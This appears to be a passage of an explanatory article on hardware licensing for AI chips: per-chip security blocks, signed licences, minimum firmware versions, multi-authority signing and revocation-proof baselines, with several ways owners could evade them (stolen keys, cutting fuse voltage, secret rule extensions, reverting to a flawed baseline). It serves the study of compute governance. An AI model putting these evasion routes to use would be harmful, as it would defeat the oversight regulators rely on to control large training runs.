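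A one-way link also makes short licences practical, since hourly licences for 100,000 chips would need only about 21 kilobits per second. The chip's memory is a tighter constraint, because hourly licences use about 26,000 serial numbers in three years, far more than a chip could record in the tens or hundreds of spare fuses that Petrie expects.

If a chip has no protected memory, it can generate a random number each time it starts and ask the regulator to sign it. An old licence then fails because it contains the wrong number, but the chip has to send a message out at every start.

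### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker who defeats a single firmware check can unlock the whole chip. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) avoids this with thousands of "security blocks" that each check licences separately. A block could control an addition circuit or a switch that routes data left or right.

When the power comes on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip sends to the authority. The authority returns a signed licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. While the allowance is zero, the block disables its piece of logic, so the chip doesn't calculate correctly.

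The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors and a similar share of its area. The blocks could still complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop permitted work.

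To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of its blocks without damaging the logic they control. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means more than 50 million precise alterations. But a stolen signing key, or a flaw in the signature method, would defeat all the blocks at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs on each chip.

One licensing scheme uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence must include the values of 50 bits that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an owner who has recorded them all knows at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all of the about 34 million combinations would take about a year at one guess per second.

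The random numbers have to leave the chip, so these designs need more than a one-way link. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes and warns that owners of isolated data centers may fear that it could carry secrets out. At one 16-byte number per block, 10 kilobytes covers about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

Another variant replaces the random number with the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The authority can predict this combination, so the licence could arrive through a one-way link. Daily licences for five years would require about 2,000 one-time fuses in each block. Burning a fuse needs a high voltage from outside the block, and an owner who cut off that voltage might be able to reuse a licence.

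Existing chips cannot gain these blocks through an update. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches "requires R&D", the same rating as on-chip metering.

### What each input restores

Licences are one kind of signed input. The table lists what several kinds would add to a chip that otherwise relies on local rules.

| Signed input | What it restores | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
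| Licence with an allowance | Approval, and the power to withdraw it | Decide who should get one |
| New value for a limit | Revision of the threshold | Choose the number |
| Minimum firmware version | Installation of corrections | Find the flaw and fix it |
| Auditor's signature on a hash | Immediate use of outside data | Inspect the data |
| Location certificate | Permission for particular countries | Run the reference servers |

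A licence can apply to all work or only to work above a limit. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that a developer would receive for very large training runs after passing an audit, and signatures that approve a single run. Such a signature could let chips in a fixed set join a larger cluster for an approved project. The chips would return to their set when the signature expired.

Licences also let the regulator calculate an upper limit on each owner's total compute by adding up the allowances it has issued to that owner, which no single chip can do. This limit is loose if allowances are in clock cycles, because an H100 at top speed with 8-bit numbers performs about five times as many operations per cycle as in the example above. The regulator also cannot tell from the sum whether the owner trained one large model or many small ones.

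Petrie and Aarne would include a minimum firmware version in each licence to make owners install fixes. If version 6 has a flaw and version 7 repairs it, the next licence can require version 7, and the chip stops unless the owner installs that version. An owner with a three-month licence can put off the update for up to three months. The method fails if the flaw lets the owner switch off the licence check itself, because the chip then needs no further licences.

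An auditor can vouch for a dataset of any size by signing a single 32-byte hash of it, so the chips can use the data without a delay. The chips then depend on the auditor's honesty.

None of these signatures shows how people will use the chip's results. If a regulator knows the plans of the two laboratories that process the same chemistry papers, it can license one and refuse the other. But if the second laboratory deceives the regulator, it gets a valid licence too. A laboratory with a licence for medical research could also use part of its allowance to look for toxins.

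*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, divides the work between people and the chip. People periodically decide whether an agent may continue and, if so, sign a licence with a budget and an expiry date. The chip counts each use against the budget without contacting anyone. People outside the device judge whether the agent has caused harm.

### The power to switch chips off

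An authority that issues licences can disable an owner's chips without sending any command, by not renewing their licences. Nvidia rejected such controls in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post points out that hospitals use Nvidia's processors in scanners and that air-traffic radar systems depend on them. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

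Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, which would spare most of that equipment. But states would still have reason to object to remote disabling. Ansari considers the main objection political rather than technical, because many states would not accept giving one authority so much leverage. If all copies of the signing key were accidentally lost, every chip that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

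One reply is to divide the power among several authorities. If there are *n* authorities and a licence needs *k* signatures, then:

refusals needed to stop a chip = *n* − *k* + 1

The table shows the effect for five authorities.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring only one signature protects owners best, because all five authorities would have to agree to disable a chip. But it also lets any state license its own forbidden training run. Requiring all five signatures prevents that but gives each authority a veto. Petrie mentions two-thirds as a possible compromise.

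Changes to the rules need a separate procedure, which must also cover changes to the firmware because it contains the authorities' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to adjust a number within an agreed range than to replace the whole system. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which all the major states must sign each new set of rules, and each set expires after about three months. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign, so that everyone else's chips would stop when the rules expired. To prevent this, the system could let a majority extend the existing rules.

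Extensions create another loophole. If three states agree on stricter rules, two of them could secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centers. The chips there would receive a valid extension and could not detect that newer rules exist. The states could keep their signing keys in tamper-proof devices designed not to sign conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

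Ansari rates shared control of training runs "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one does not respond.

### A minimum that no one can revoke

Another reply to the objection is to guarantee that chips keep some function without a licence. Petrie and colleagues compare such a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. Under the RAND scheme, which slows unlicensed chips to 1% of their performance, 100,000 unlicensed H100s would still do as much work as 1,000 at full speed, and would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

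The local limits from the previous section could provide a more useful minimum for chips without a licence, which would work at full speed in sets of 256 with slow connections outside each set. Text services could continue even if every authority refused to sign a licence, and only developers who wanted larger clusters would need approval.

Petrie and colleagues also consider permanently permitting particular workloads, such as a common simulation or an approved language model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that run finished models might then never need a licence. But an authority could not withdraw its approval if a model later turned out to be dangerous.

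Aarne and Petrie describe a related option, the ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Manufacturers would start with strict limits, and owners would install updates voluntarily because each one let them do more. The authorities could never take back a permission, so they would have to be very cautious about granting one.

Any guaranteed minimum has a drawback, because owners can refuse corrections to it. Suppose a flaw in the baseline lets sets of 256 chips exchange data at full speed. Even owners with newer rules could return their chips to the flawed baseline by letting their licences expire. A cluster of 100,000 chips could then train a frontier model without any approval.

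Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology and suggest adding it later. A manufacturer could limit the damage from a flaw by giving the baseline a fixed end date, but after that date the owner would again depend entirely on licences.
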